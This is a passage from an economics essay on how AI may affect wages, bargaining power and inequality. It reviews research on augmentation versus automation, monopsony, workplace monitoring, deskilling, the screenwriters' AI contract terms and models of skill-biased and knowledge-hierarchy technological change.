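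The second row assumes that firms compete for workers until workers receive the whole gain. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of the AI may have enough market power to take it instead. In the last row, pay stays at 60, the skilled worker has lost her premium, the others have gained nothing, and employers or the AI company keep 72. The taxi example probably lies somewhere between the two. It also shows how a technology can spread work while concentrating control. London cab drivers' main asset was their own knowledge, while Uber drivers rely on one company's app to find customers and set the fare.

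Agrawal and colleagues also question whether augmentation has a good record. Computers and the internet did things no human could, as Brynjolfsson hopes AI will. But these technologies mostly benefited well-educated people who were already well paid, and computers displaced many middle-wage clerical and factory workers. The three economists therefore want engineers to look for skills that earn outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills.

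### Can expertise spread and stay valuable?

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Joshua Gans wrote an annoyed response early in 2026, arguing that the two halves of this definition conflict. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people a capability makes the related expertise less scarce.

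He compares such tools to schools. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, until universal education made literacy ordinary. Hardly anyone thinks this was bad for workers. Yet schools level expertise, and under the scheme, technologies that do so have mixed effects.

Both claims can be true, because a skill can spread and still become more valuable if demand for it grows faster than the number of people who have it. But predicting that requires knowing about demand as well as the tool, which is close to Gans's point. His comparison has its own weakness, though, because people who learn to read can take the skill to any employer, whereas a mechanic who gets her expertise from a hard hat loses it when she returns the hat at the end of her shift.

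Gans also asks which market failure would justify steering AI. With fossil fuels, economists could point to the unpriced cost of pollution, and he can't find anything as clear in the case for pro-worker AI. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, repeats the question and adds that government planners know too little to pick winning technologies or foresee their effects. The objection about market failure seems a little unfair to Acemoglu and colleagues, because a manager who automates to get rid of a union, even though total output falls, is a fairly clear case of private and social interests conflicting. Still, nobody knows how common such managers are, so it is hard to say how much steering they would justify.

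### How much more will people buy?

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that AI's effect on labor depends on the economy rather than on AI itself. His simplest example is fertilizer, which helps a farm produce more without taking over any of the workers' tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Automation can have the opposite effect. If it makes a product much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers, even though each unit takes less labor. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

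A simple calculation shows how much depends on the customers. Assume that labor is the only input, wages are fixed, and prices fall in line with costs. If productivity rises by 25 percent, each unit takes 20 percent less labor and the price falls by 20 percent. How much more people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Sales grow by a factor of 1.25^ε, and dividing by 1.25 gives the change in the labor needed:

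1.25^(ε − 1)

| Price elasticity (ε) | Change in price | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20% | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | −20% | +25% | 0 |
| 2 | −20% | +56% | +25% |

Whether a productivity gain comes from augmentation or automation makes no difference to the number of jobs. A tool that makes people 25 percent faster at everything reduces the labor needed per unit of output by 20 percent, and so does a machine that takes over a fifth of their work at almost no cost.

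But if sellers face little competition and leave the price unchanged, customers buy no more than before. Employment then falls by 20 percent whatever the elasticity, and the sellers keep the savings.

Tadepalli takes a more complicated case from Oks (2026), *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. ATMs took over part of a teller's work, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The iPhone wasn't designed to imitate a teller, but it made mobile banking possible, so people stopped needing branches and tellers lost their jobs.

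Both halves of this story need qualification. According to Oks, the number of tellers at the average branch fell by more than a third from 1988 to 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Together, these figures suggest that the total number of tellers stayed about level or fell slightly. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches. Tadepalli says the iPhone meets Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of a pro-worker technology, but it let customers and software do some of the tellers' tasks instead of helping tellers do them, which looks a lot like automation. The example still shows that people can lose their jobs to a product that nobody designed to replace them.

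Autor and colleagues' study also found that augmenting patents raised employment and automating ones lowered it, which would be strange if the type of technology made no difference. Tadepalli has a possible answer. Their measure of augmentation identifies inventions that improve what an occupation sells, which probably raises demand, so the patents may support his view as much as theirs.

A better objection is that he is writing about demand for labor, while the argument for augmentation is also about power. Demand determines how many mechanics an airline wants at a given wage, but whether it could do without any particular mechanic depends partly on the tool. An untrained person can do the work with the Automator but not with the AMT Assistant, however many people want to fly.

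Tadepalli separates policies that try to change the technology, such as research grants and prizes, from those that try to change the incentives around it, such as taxes, competition law and worker representation. He thinks the first kind is hopeless because nobody can certify a tool in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues praise software that helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions, but they admit its effect depends on whether the patent office uses the time saved to hire fewer examiners. Tadepalli finds the incentive policies more coherent, but would call them redistribution.

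### A smaller share of a larger output

Autor and Kausik (2026) show in *Resolving the automation paradox* that wages can rise while labor's share of income falls, and that the falling share may even cause the rise. People who worry about automation often point to that falling share. Autor is also one of the economists behind the case for pro-worker AI, so the two sides of this debate overlap.

The average hourly wage equals labor's share multiplied by output per hour. If workers get 60 percent of an hourly output of $100, they earn $60. If automation cuts their share to 55 percent, they earn more only if hourly output rises above about $109. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. If labor's share were above that level, a smaller share would raise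 wages because output would grow by more than enough to offset it.

They then fitted a standard equation for output to data from the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, and estimated that labor's share is above this point in all twelve. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in labor's share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, say) would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other countries labor's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent of the actual increase.

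These numbers are less certain than the theorem. They come from a fitted equation that explains less than a quarter of the variation in the American data, not from observing how wages changed after particular machines arrived. The equation also uses the logarithm of capital per hour, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the estimate. The whole argument also depends on competition. Autor and Kausik say that if labor's share falls because companies have gained market power, wages should fall too.

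Even if the estimates are right, higher wages don't necessarily mean more power. The worker in the first bargaining example produces 60 and earns 35, and her employer could get 10 without her. Suppose automation spreads and the whole economy becomes richer, so that she now produces 100, other jobs would pay her 40, and her employer could get 50 without her. If they split the surplus evenly, her wage rises to 45.

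| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 35 | 45 |
| Worker's share of output | 58% | 45% |
| Worker's loss if she leaves | 15 | 5 |
| Employer's loss if she leaves | 15 | 5 |

She is better paid, and she can leave a bad job more easily because she has less to lose. But her employer also has less to lose if she goes, so threatening to leave is less likely to change how the firm treats her. In Marinescu and Rosenfeld's terms, exit has become easier and voice weaker.

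Autor and Kausik are more worried about politics. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, they fear that concentrated ownership of capital could endanger democracy. They point to mineral-rich countries, which tend to have low labor shares and poor records of democracy. Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public fund, is an exception. They hope that, in the best case, better-paid workers would buy shares themselves.

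### Employers who set wages

All these arguments rely heavily on competition. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that supports unions, thinks employers don't compete much for American workers. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that economists' views on technology depend mainly on which labor market model they start from.

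In a competitive market, an employer that pays slightly less than the going rate loses its workers. Supply and demand determine pay, so when a group's pay falls a long way, economists look for a change in supply or demand, and new technology is an obvious candidate. But if employers have some power over wages, pay can vary within a wide range at the same level of employment, and unions, minimum wages and the unemployment rate help determine where in that range it falls. Bivens and Zipperer think this explains why large increases in the minimum wage often have no significant effect on employment.

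Employers don't need to be few in number to have this power. Following the economist Alan Manning, Bivens and Zipperer point out that changing jobs is a nuisance. People have to search, rearrange child care and commutes, switch health insurance and leave friends behind, so many stay when another employer would pay a bit more. Economists call the resulting power monopsony. In the textbook version, if a firm that raises its wage by 1 percent ends up with e percent more workers, its most profitable wage is

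w = y × e/(1 + e)

where y is what an additional worker adds to revenue. At e = 4, workers get 80 percent of what they add. The estimate of 65 cents on the dollar for American manufacturing workers corresponds to an e of a little under 2. New technology can raise y, but a worker's share depends on e, which is about how easily people can leave.

Bivens and Zipperer also point out that unemployment since the Second World War has tended to be lower when productivity grew quickly, the opposite of what we would expect if technology were what hurt workers. The internet spread in the late 1990s, when productivity accelerated, unemployment was very low, and most workers got healthy raises. The mix of occupations also changed about half as fast after 2000 as in the 1940s.

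David Autor and Anna Salomons estimated in 2018 that a 1 percent productivity gain in one sector reduces employment there by about 0.1 percent. In the formula above, this corresponds to a price elasticity of about 0.9. But cheaper inputs and extra spending create more jobs in other sectors than the first sector loses.

This is good evidence against the idea that productivity growth causes mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence against Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that automation greatly widened wage gaps while adding very little to productivity, because automation of that kind would hardly appear in the productivity statistics. Their latest model also includes pay above the competitive level, so critics can't dismiss it for assuming perfect competition.

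The most optimistic forecasts that Bivens and Zipperer cited in March 2024 had AI adding about 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, and they accepted that AI might be the exception. They expected AI-specific policies to do little for workers, and preferred stronger unions, better unemployment insurance and low unemployment. EPI's later *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* still puts collective bargaining first, but now also calls for a ban on the most egregious uses of AI.

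### Technology that makes workers easier to watch

The kind of monitoring that Teleperformance uses on its call-center staff is older than generative AI. *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) gives the example of truck drivers. Before the 1980s, a trucking company had only a vague idea of where its drivers were. Companies can now use satellites to track the truck and the behavior of its engine. Drivers need the same skills as before, but they have lost most of the slack in their schedules.

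In the model, a firm can't observe effort perfectly, so it pays people more than they could get elsewhere, which makes them afraid of losing the job. Each worker then chooses the effort x that maximizes

p(x) × (w − c(x) − h)

Here w is the wage, c(x) is how unpleasant the effort is, h is the worker's fallback, and p(x) rises with the time the worker can expect to keep the job. Better monitoring makes slackers more likely to get caught, so p depends more on effort and workers work harder.

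What happens to their pay is less obvious. Skott and Guy simulated an economy with two equally large groups of workers who start out identical, and then made one group ten times easier to monitor. The results depend on how easily firms can use one group in place of the other. (Wages are multiples of the unemployment benefit.)

| | Effort, monitored group | Wage, monitored group | Unemployment, monitored group | Wage, other group |
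|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.45 | 4.45 | 21% | 4.45 |
| After, groups fairly easy to substitute | 0.72 | 5.73 | 18% | 5.90 |
| After, groups harder to substitute | 0.69 | 4.63 | 19% | 6.73 |
| After, groups very hard to substitute | 0.61 | 2.55 | 25% | 8.11 |

When drivers work harder, it is as if the economy had more of them. If firms can use more driving in place of other work, they hire more drivers, and both wages and employment rise. The drivers are then better off even counting the extra effort, because poor monitoring was wasteful for everyone. If firms need drivers and managers in nearly fixed proportions, the extra effort makes driving abundant and its price falls, while managers gain. Skott and Guy consider the second case more realistic. They say monitoring could have a large effect on inequality, but don't claim it explains the whole rise.

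In this model, a pay gap opens between two groups with the same skills because one has become easier to supervise. Economists often infer from a widening pay gap that new technology rewards skill, but easier supervision could also be the cause.

However, the model fits awkwardly with the view that technology is neutral, because in the model the technology shifts power. Bivens and Zipperer reply that the same device could serve the drivers. Truckers often wait hours or days at ports without pay, and a tracker could prove that they were working. Bivens and Zipperer imagine that if the device had appeared in the 1950s, the Teamsters, then a powerful union, would have refused it. This is plausible but hypothetical, and the two uses aren't equally likely, because employers usually buy the equipment and keep the data. Without a strong union, they will probably decide what it records.

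### Deskilling

An older argument holds that managers reorganize work partly to depend less on skilled people. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made it in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that modern management separates the planning of work from its execution. Engineers and managers take over the planning and leave workers to carry out simple steps.

Braverman emphasized a point from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. An employer who hires a craftsman for a whole job pays the craftsman's rate even for the easy parts. Suppose a job takes 40 hours, 4 of which require real skill, and skilled labor costs $50 an hour and unskilled labor $20. A craftsman would cost $2,000. If the employer splits the job, it costs $920, and most of the people doing it are easy to replace. Employers can split jobs without machines, though machines often make it easier.

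Braverman's best-known example is the machine tool that follows coded instructions. He saw no technical reason why machinists couldn't write the instructions themselves. Companies moved the programming into an office because that was cheaper and gave management more control. In his account, managers chose the deskilling that the machine made possible.

Braverman's thesis goes too far as a general law of modern work. Much of the new work in the United States since 1980 has been in well-paid professions, and critics have long complained that he paid little attention to workers who resisted. The thesis works better as a warning about what managers may do when nobody stops them. A company could use the same AI model to help experienced staff with hard cases or to write scripts for new hires.

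### What the screenwriters won

Hollywood's writers are probably the clearest case of workers who set terms for AI before it had changed their jobs much. The studios at first rejected the union's proposals on generative AI, according to an article on the website of Rutgers University's labor school. The writers' strike lasted 148 days (DLA Piper, 2023) and ended in September 2023 with a contract that regulates AI without banning it.

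The Writers Guild of America summarizes the main terms. AI can't write or rewrite literary material, and what it produces doesn't count as source material. If it did, a studio could generate a rough draft, hire someone to fix it, and give that person less credit for adapting an existing work. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to, and it must tell them when material it gives them contains AI output. The two sides didn't settle whether studios may train AI on scripts, and the union only reserved the right to object.

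The same contract sets minimum staffing. A series with 7 to 12 episodes needs at least five writers, and one with 13 or more needs at least six, unless a single writer does every episode. This rule isn't specific to AI, but it may protect jobs better than some rules that are, because a studio can't respond to faster writing by hiring fewer writers than the minimum.

In the bargaining formula, a union usually raises β, the worker's share of the surplus. The AI rules also lower v, the employer's fallback, by making a machine's draft a much less useful substitute for a writer's. By letting writers refuse the tool, the contract leaves much of the choice between augmentation and automation to them.

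The rules have lasted so far. According to the WGA's summary, the next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps all the 2023 protections. Studios must now also notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems, and the union can ask to discuss payment but is not guaranteed any. Nobody went on strike this time. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that writers approved their contract in April and that actors ratified theirs, which includes protections against synthetic performers, in June.

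But a contract can't make studios produce more shows. The union's summary says that a contraction of the industry has reduced jobs and strained the union's health fund, without attributing this to AI. Most minimum rates rose 5 percent in the first year of the 2023 contract and 1.5 percent in the first year of the new one.

### What institutions depend on

The writers' success also supports the other side of the argument. Their strike hurt the studios because the studios had no other good source of scripts in 2023. If AI had been able to write them well enough, the studios could have kept filming at least some of their shows, and the union would have had much less bargaining power. On this view, institutions can win pay and rules for workers whom employers need, but they can't make employers need them.

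The bargaining formula leads to the same conclusion. A stronger union gets a larger share of the surplus, β, but that share is only worth something if there is a surplus to divide. When the worker produces 60 and could get 20 elsewhere, a machine worth 40 to the employer reduces the surplus to zero, so the union gains nothing by raising its share from 50 to 70 percent. Agrawal and colleagues, who are otherwise relaxed about automation, find that the possibility of AI can eliminate skilled workers' premium even if no firm adopts it. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank that wants stronger unions, concedes that worker power can soften the loss of jobs to technology but can't entirely prevent it.

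Strong institutions may even encourage employers to automate. Unions made their members' jobs more attractive to automate if they won part of the wage premium that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in automated jobs.

This reply applies much better to strikes than to laws. A minimum wage protects workers who are easy to replace, such as school crossing guards, as well as surgeons. Unemployment insurance and public health care also give workers better fallbacks, whether or not employers need those workers. Even in strikes, workers who are hard to replace can sometimes protect those who aren't, and actors were on strike alongside the writers for part of 2023. But allies can lose their leverage too, and legislatures can repeal laws. The writers' protections come up for renegotiation in 2030, and how well the writers do will depend partly on how good AI is at writing scripts by then.

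## The case that augmentation favors people who are already ahead

Hollywood's writers could set terms for AI because they had a strong union and a skill that studios couldn't easily replace. Most workers have neither, so some economists suspect that augmentation mainly helps people who are already doing well. Good tools improve these people's work the most, the economists argue, and they are better placed to keep the gains. The main evidence for this view is that as computers spread through American workplaces, educated workers pulled ahead and wage inequality rose.

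Economists use the term "skill-biased technological change" for technology that raises demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. If AI has this effect, a policy of augmenting workers could concentrate income, and perhaps power, among professionals.

### The standard equation

What Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, call the canonical model divides workers into two groups, usually those with a college education and those without. Relative pay is then

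ln(wH/wL) = ((σ − 1)/σ) ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

Here wH and wL are the wages of skilled and less skilled workers, and H and L are the numbers of each. AH and AL are their productivities, which rise with labor-augmenting technology in the narrow sense. The elasticity σ now measures how easily employers can substitute one group of workers for the other, rather than capital for labor.

A common estimate of σ is 1.4, which makes the first coefficient about 0.29 and the second about 0.71. Suppose skilled workers earn $30 an hour and less skilled workers earn $20, a ratio of 1.5. A tool that makes only the skilled workers 20 percent more productive raises ln(AH/AL) by 0.18 and the wage ratio by about 5 percent, to 1.58. If the tool instead makes only the less skilled workers 20 percent more productive, the ratio falls by about 5 percent, to 1.42. So augmentation can widen or narrow the wage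 gap, depending on which workers it makes more productive.

The direction of the effect also depends on σ. If σ were 0.5, the tool for skilled workers would lower their relative pay by 17 percent. This could happen if architects and builders had to work in nearly fixed proportions, because faster architects would soon run out of builders. If σ were exactly 1, neither tool would change relative pay.

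The last term describes education. With σ at 1.4, a 10 percent rise in the number of skilled workers relative to others lowers the wage ratio by about 7 percent. A rise of 7 or 8 percent in their relative number would cancel the effect of the tool for skilled workers.

### Education and technology in a race

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, applied this framework to surveys of about 1.4 million American workers. In 1969, college graduates in their first years of work earned 61 percent more than high school graduates with similar experience. The gap fell to 44 percent in 1979 and rose to 82 percent in 1987. This timing fits the framework, because the supply of graduates grew unusually fast in the 1970s and slowly in the 1980s. Assuming that demand for graduates rose steadily, Katz and Murphy estimated σ at 1.41 and accounted for about half of the variation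 in the college premium.

Katz and Murphy were somewhat skeptical of an estimate based on only 25 years. A bigger problem for the argument about technology is that their equation contains no measure of technology, only a time trend, which could include anything that steadily raised demand for graduates. But they did find that most of the shift in demand happened within industries and occupations, as it would if technology were responsible.

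*The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2007) compares the supply of educated workers with the demand for them from 1890 to 2005. The college wage premium was about as high in 2005 as in 1915, though it fell for much of the period between. Wage gaps between education levels narrowed from 1915 to 1980 largely because schooling expanded faster than demand for educated workers, starting with the rapid spread of high schools from around 1910.

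In the 1920s, the economist Paul Douglas suggested that office machines were also making clerical skills less valuable. Goldin and Katz reject this as the main explanation because earnings fell almost as much in white-collar occupations where the technology had barely changed. The largest leveling of American pay in the past century was therefore probably due more to schools than to machines that made skilled work easier.

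Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) update the estimates to 2017 in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* and put σ at 1.62. The relative supply of college-educated workers grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1939 to 1979, and by 2.1 percent a year after that. They calculate that this slowdown explains 62 percent of the change from a slowly falling college premium to a rapidly rising one. On this account, technology favored educated workers in both periods, and the pay gap widened mainly because the supply of those workers grew more slowly after 1979.

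The race between education and technology explains recent inequality less well than earlier inequality. Since 2000, most of the increase in inequality has been among people with similar levels of education, especially college graduates. A year of postgraduate study was associated with about 7 percent higher pay in 1980 and 19 percent higher pay in 2017. So even if AI narrowed the pay gap between graduates and everyone else, it could widen the gap between an ordinary graduate and a leading surgeon.

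### Computers and pencils

In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), Alan Krueger tried to measure the effect of computers more directly. He found that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 percent more than otherwise similar people who didn't. DiNardo and Pischke responded with a 1997 paper subtitled *Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?*, which found a similar premium for computer users in Germany, but also large premiums for people who used pencils or worked sitting down. Since pencils presumably hadn't made anyone's skills more valuable, the obvious explanation is that people with well-paid jobs tend to work at desks. The same problem affects comparisons between workers who use AI and workers who don't.

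*The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) studies Norway, where a public program with limited funding extended broadband gradually. Firms in some places therefore got access earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with their workers. Broadband raised the wages and productivity of skilled workers and lowered those of unskilled workers. The paper also finds suggestive evidence that broadband helped skilled workers with abstract problems and replaced unskilled workers in routine tasks. Because of the gradual rollout, the study supports the claim that a technology can favor people who are ahead much better than a simple correlation would. But it covers one technology in one country and can't show how much of the general rise in inequality computers caused.

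Card and DiNardo (2002) objected that skill-biased technology doesn't fit the timing of American wage inequality, which rose sharply in the early 1980s, when personal computers were still new, and then stabilized in the 1990s while computer technology kept advancing. The falling real value of the minimum wage fits the early 1980s better. Card and DiNardo also pointed out that skill-biased technology doesn't explain changes in the pay gaps between men and women and between Black and white workers.

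Autor, Goldin and Katz face the same difficulty, because they estimate that growth in demand for graduates slowed from the early 1990s, which they call puzzling. Earlier work by Goldin and Katz offers a possible reply. They think technology has favored educated workers for at least a century. If so, a fall in the number of new graduates could have raised the college premium in the 1980s even if technological change didn't speed up. But this defends the theory of a race between education and technology by giving computers a smaller role.

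### When one worker's tool is another's replacement

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers can take over routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, because people can reduce those tasks to explicit rules. Computers can't easily replace people who solve unfamiliar problems or persuade clients, but they do give those people cheaper calculations and information. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that this difference could explain about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

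Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, write the earlier paper's production function as

Y = (Lr + K)^α × Ln^(1 − α)

Lr is routine labor, K is computers that do the same work, and Ln is nonroutine labor. Suppose α is one half and there are 100 workers of each kind. Then computers arrive that can do the work of 44 routine workers.

| | Before computers | After computers |
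|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 120 |
| Income of nonroutine workers | 50 | 60 |
| Income of routine workers | 50 | 42 |
| Income of computer owners | 0 | 18 |

In this example the same computers augment one group and automate the work of the other.

Routine jobs were often in the middle of the pay scale. Cleaning and personal care pay less, but computers couldn't do them, so employment grew at both ends of the scale while clerical and production jobs disappeared, a pattern economists call polarization. The canonical model can't describe it well because it has only two kinds of workers and no tasks that can move between workers and machines.

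Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, also find that the canonical equation can explain the rise in the college premium between 1963 and 1987 only if the productivity of skilled workers grew by 11.3 percent a year. That would have raised economy-wide productivity by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it grew by 1.2 percent. The canonical model implies that less skilled workers' real wages should have risen as well, but they fell. If machines instead took over less skilled workers' tasks, the same rise in the premium could have come with productivity growth of only 0.54 percent a year.

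This weakens the historical case against augmentation. If automation caused much of the rise in inequality, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's later estimates also suggest, then the computer age mostly shows what happens when machines replace less skilled workers, and is weaker evidence about tools that assist them.

But *Unpacking Skill Bias* also suggests that most of the recent benefits of new tasks have gone to educated workers. Between 1947 and 1987, American industries that gained more new tasks shifted toward workers without college degrees. Between 1987 and 2016, they shifted toward graduates, and a 10 percent larger gain from new tasks went with a 7 percent larger rise in relative demand for graduates. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure new tasks indirectly, from increases in labor's share of income that input prices can't explain. The finding is still a warning for supporters of augmentation,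 because new task creation is the one kind of technology that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call unambiguously pro-worker.

### AI that works alone and AI that only helps

AI needn't repeat the pattern of computers, because it can do work that nobody knows how to reduce to rules. The most detailed theory of who would gain is in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023). The paper builds on the older idea of a knowledge hierarchy, in which firms exist partly so that experts don't have to spend their time on easy work.

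Each person in the model has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. Someone takes on a piece of work, such as drafting a contract, and meets a problem of unknown difficulty. If they can't solve it, they can ask a more knowledgeable person, and the question takes up a fraction h of that person's time. One expert can therefore support

n = 1/(h(1 − z))

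workers. If h is one half, an expert can support two workers who know nothing or four who can solve half of their problems.

The less knowledgeable people become workers, and the more knowledgeable become "solvers", who only answer questions. The best solvers work with the best workers, who ask fewer questions, so each solver can help a larger team. A solver's extra knowledge is useful to everyone on the team, so pay rises steeply near the top.

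Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge and so numerous that human time is the scarce resource. Both autonomous agents and assisting agents, or co-pilots, can answer questions, but only autonomous agents can do the work themselves.

If AI agents are autonomous but only as knowledgeable as an ordinary worker, they compete with the least knowledgeable people for routine work. The best problem solvers supervise agents instead of helping human workers, so the remaining workers get help from people who know less. Ide and Talamàs see something like this in investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over work that used to involve both.

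If the same agents can only assist, they don't compete with people for routine work, and anyone can ask them for help. There are more agents than people can use, so the price of using one falls to zero, and the least knowledgeable people keep everything they produce with AI's help. Experts face less demand for their advice.

For their graphs, Ide and Talamàs assume that knowledge is spread evenly across the population and that h is one half. A basic AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems and an advanced one 85 percent. Solving the model with these values gives the following incomes, measured in problems solved.

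| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI that works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI that only assists | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI that works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI that only assists | 0.85 | 1.24 |

These results are nearly the opposite of the worry about computers. AI that assists workers narrows the gap by raising incomes at the bottom and lowering them at the top, while autonomous AI, whether basic or advanced, makes the top expert richer. But total output is lower when AI is restricted to assistance.

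With the advanced autonomous AI, people up to about the 63rd percentile of knowledge and those in the top 5 percent gain, while those in between lose. Most of those who lose were well-paid solvers who now have to compete with AI. The rest were the most knowledgeable workers, who now get help from a person or AI that knows less than their previous solver. Many accountants and middle managers might be in the group that loses, even though they are ahead on most measures.

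These results depend on a few assumptions. The price of assistance falls to zero only if all firms can get the AI on equal terms, and a single supplier would presumably charge for it. The most knowledgeable people gain only while they know more than the AI. If it can solve every problem, they lose, and if there are more AI agents than there is work to do, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The model also places knowledge on one scale, where it doesn't really fit. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), a follow-up to this model, humans can know more than AI about one kind of problem and less about another. The two can then combine what they know, and it is harder to say who the most knowledgeable people are.

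### Checking the machine's work

AI also makes mistakes that people may miss unless they know the subject. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds such errors to a model of a knowledge hierarchy. In the model, when AI takes over junior workers' tasks, firms hire fewer juniors and want them to know more, because someone has to check the output. When AI assists junior workers, firms can hire people who know less. Augmentation therefore opens the job to more people, but in the bargaining formula it also improves the employer's fallback, since more applicants could replace any worker.

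In the evidence on coding agents, gains don't simply rise or fall with how much people already know. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before and after they first used Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The developers had worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month, and that average rose by 2.5 in the month they adopted the agent. Those who had previously used few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with broader experience.

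The agent apparently helped people most with what was least familiar to them. But they were all programmers, and someone who can't program might struggle to specify the work or spot a bad result. Quispe and Xu are also careful about cause and effect, since a developer may install an agent because she has already decided to start a project in a language she doesn't know.

### People who build AI and people who use it

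Jackson and Kanik's July 2026 model looks more favorable to people who are already ahead. It includes workers AI can replace, such as routine coders and translators, and workers who are needed to make AI but are also useful elsewhere, such as machine learning engineers. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, uses AI but doesn't build it or compete with it.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, as AI improves, the wages of people who can build it grow faster than total output, while those of replaceable workers fall. Jackson and Kanik call the builders "complementary" workers, but the wage result doesn't extend to everyone whose work AI complements. Doctors and teachers also use AI productively, and their wages only keep pace with output. This follows fairly directly from the production function, which gives each kind of work a fixed share of income, though Jackson and Kanik say their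 main results hold more generally.

The gap between builders and replaceable workers behaves differently from the college premium. While both still work outside the AI industry, competition ties the wage of a replaceable worker to the price of the AI that could do the job, and that price depends on what it costs to pay the people who make AI. Combining these conditions gives

wC/wS = (ΦA)^(1/c)

Here wC is the builders' wage, wS is the replaceable workers' wage, A is the productivity of AI production, c is the builders' share of the cost of making AI, and Φ is a constant. If c is one half, a 10 percent rise in A increases the wage ratio by 21 percent.

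The equation doesn't include the number of workers of each kind. In the race between education and technology, training more people narrows the gap, but here more engineers would make more AI until the gap was as wide as before. If this is right, education would still help the people who switch groups, but it would do much less for those who don't. The result depends on AI production continuing to need many skilled humans, which becomes less plausible as AI contributes more to its own development.

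### Access, ownership and reach

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent and average wages rise by 28 percent. They use a long-running survey of Americans to estimate how workers' skills affect their pay and careers, and language models to judge how far AI could automate each task, speed it up or reduce the skill it requires. They call this last effect simplification, which is close to expertise leveling.

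Simplification causes most of the narrowing, because it lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they couldn't do before. As with London's taxis, the occupations that gain the most workers are often the ones where relative pay falls the most. Automation and ordinary augmentation have little effect on the gap but account for most of the increase in average pay.

These figures assume that everyone uses AI. In practice, less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and Althoff and Reichardt estimate that adopting it also costs them more. When their model includes this cost, the wage ratio still falls by 15 percent, so the pay gap narrows, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent instead of 28 percent. Cheaper access and better training could therefore matter more than the choice between augmentation and automation. The forecast also relies on language models' judgments of what AI can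 do, and it assumes that competition sets wages, without bargaining.

Early estimates disagree about whether augmentation favors people who are already ahead. *Augmented Human Capital* (2026) reports that the wage premium from augmentation is 19 times larger at the 90th percentile of pay than at the 10th, though the ratio is so large partly because the premium at the 10th percentile is close to zero. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) instead finds that the wage gain from exposure to AI shrinks as education rises.

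Even with equal access, the owner of a business has an advantage over an employee. In the earlier bargaining example, a tool that raised an employee's output by 20 raised her pay by 10 at most. Someone doing the same work for her own clients would keep all 20, minus the cost of the tool, at least until competitors bought it too and prices fell. People with savings can afford to start such a business, or to wait longer for a better job.

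People who are already ahead also benefit more from being able to serve more customers. Economists have long argued that small differences in talent lead to large differences in income when one person can serve many customers, as recorded music allowed singers to do. Suppose one tax adviser saves each client $1,100 and another saves each client $1,000. With 20 clients each, the better adviser creates $2,000 more value. If AI lets both handle 200 clients, the difference is $20,000, and if there aren't enough clients for both, most will prefer the better adviser. AI could therefore speed up both advisers equally and still widen the gap between them, unless it also made their advice more similar in quality.

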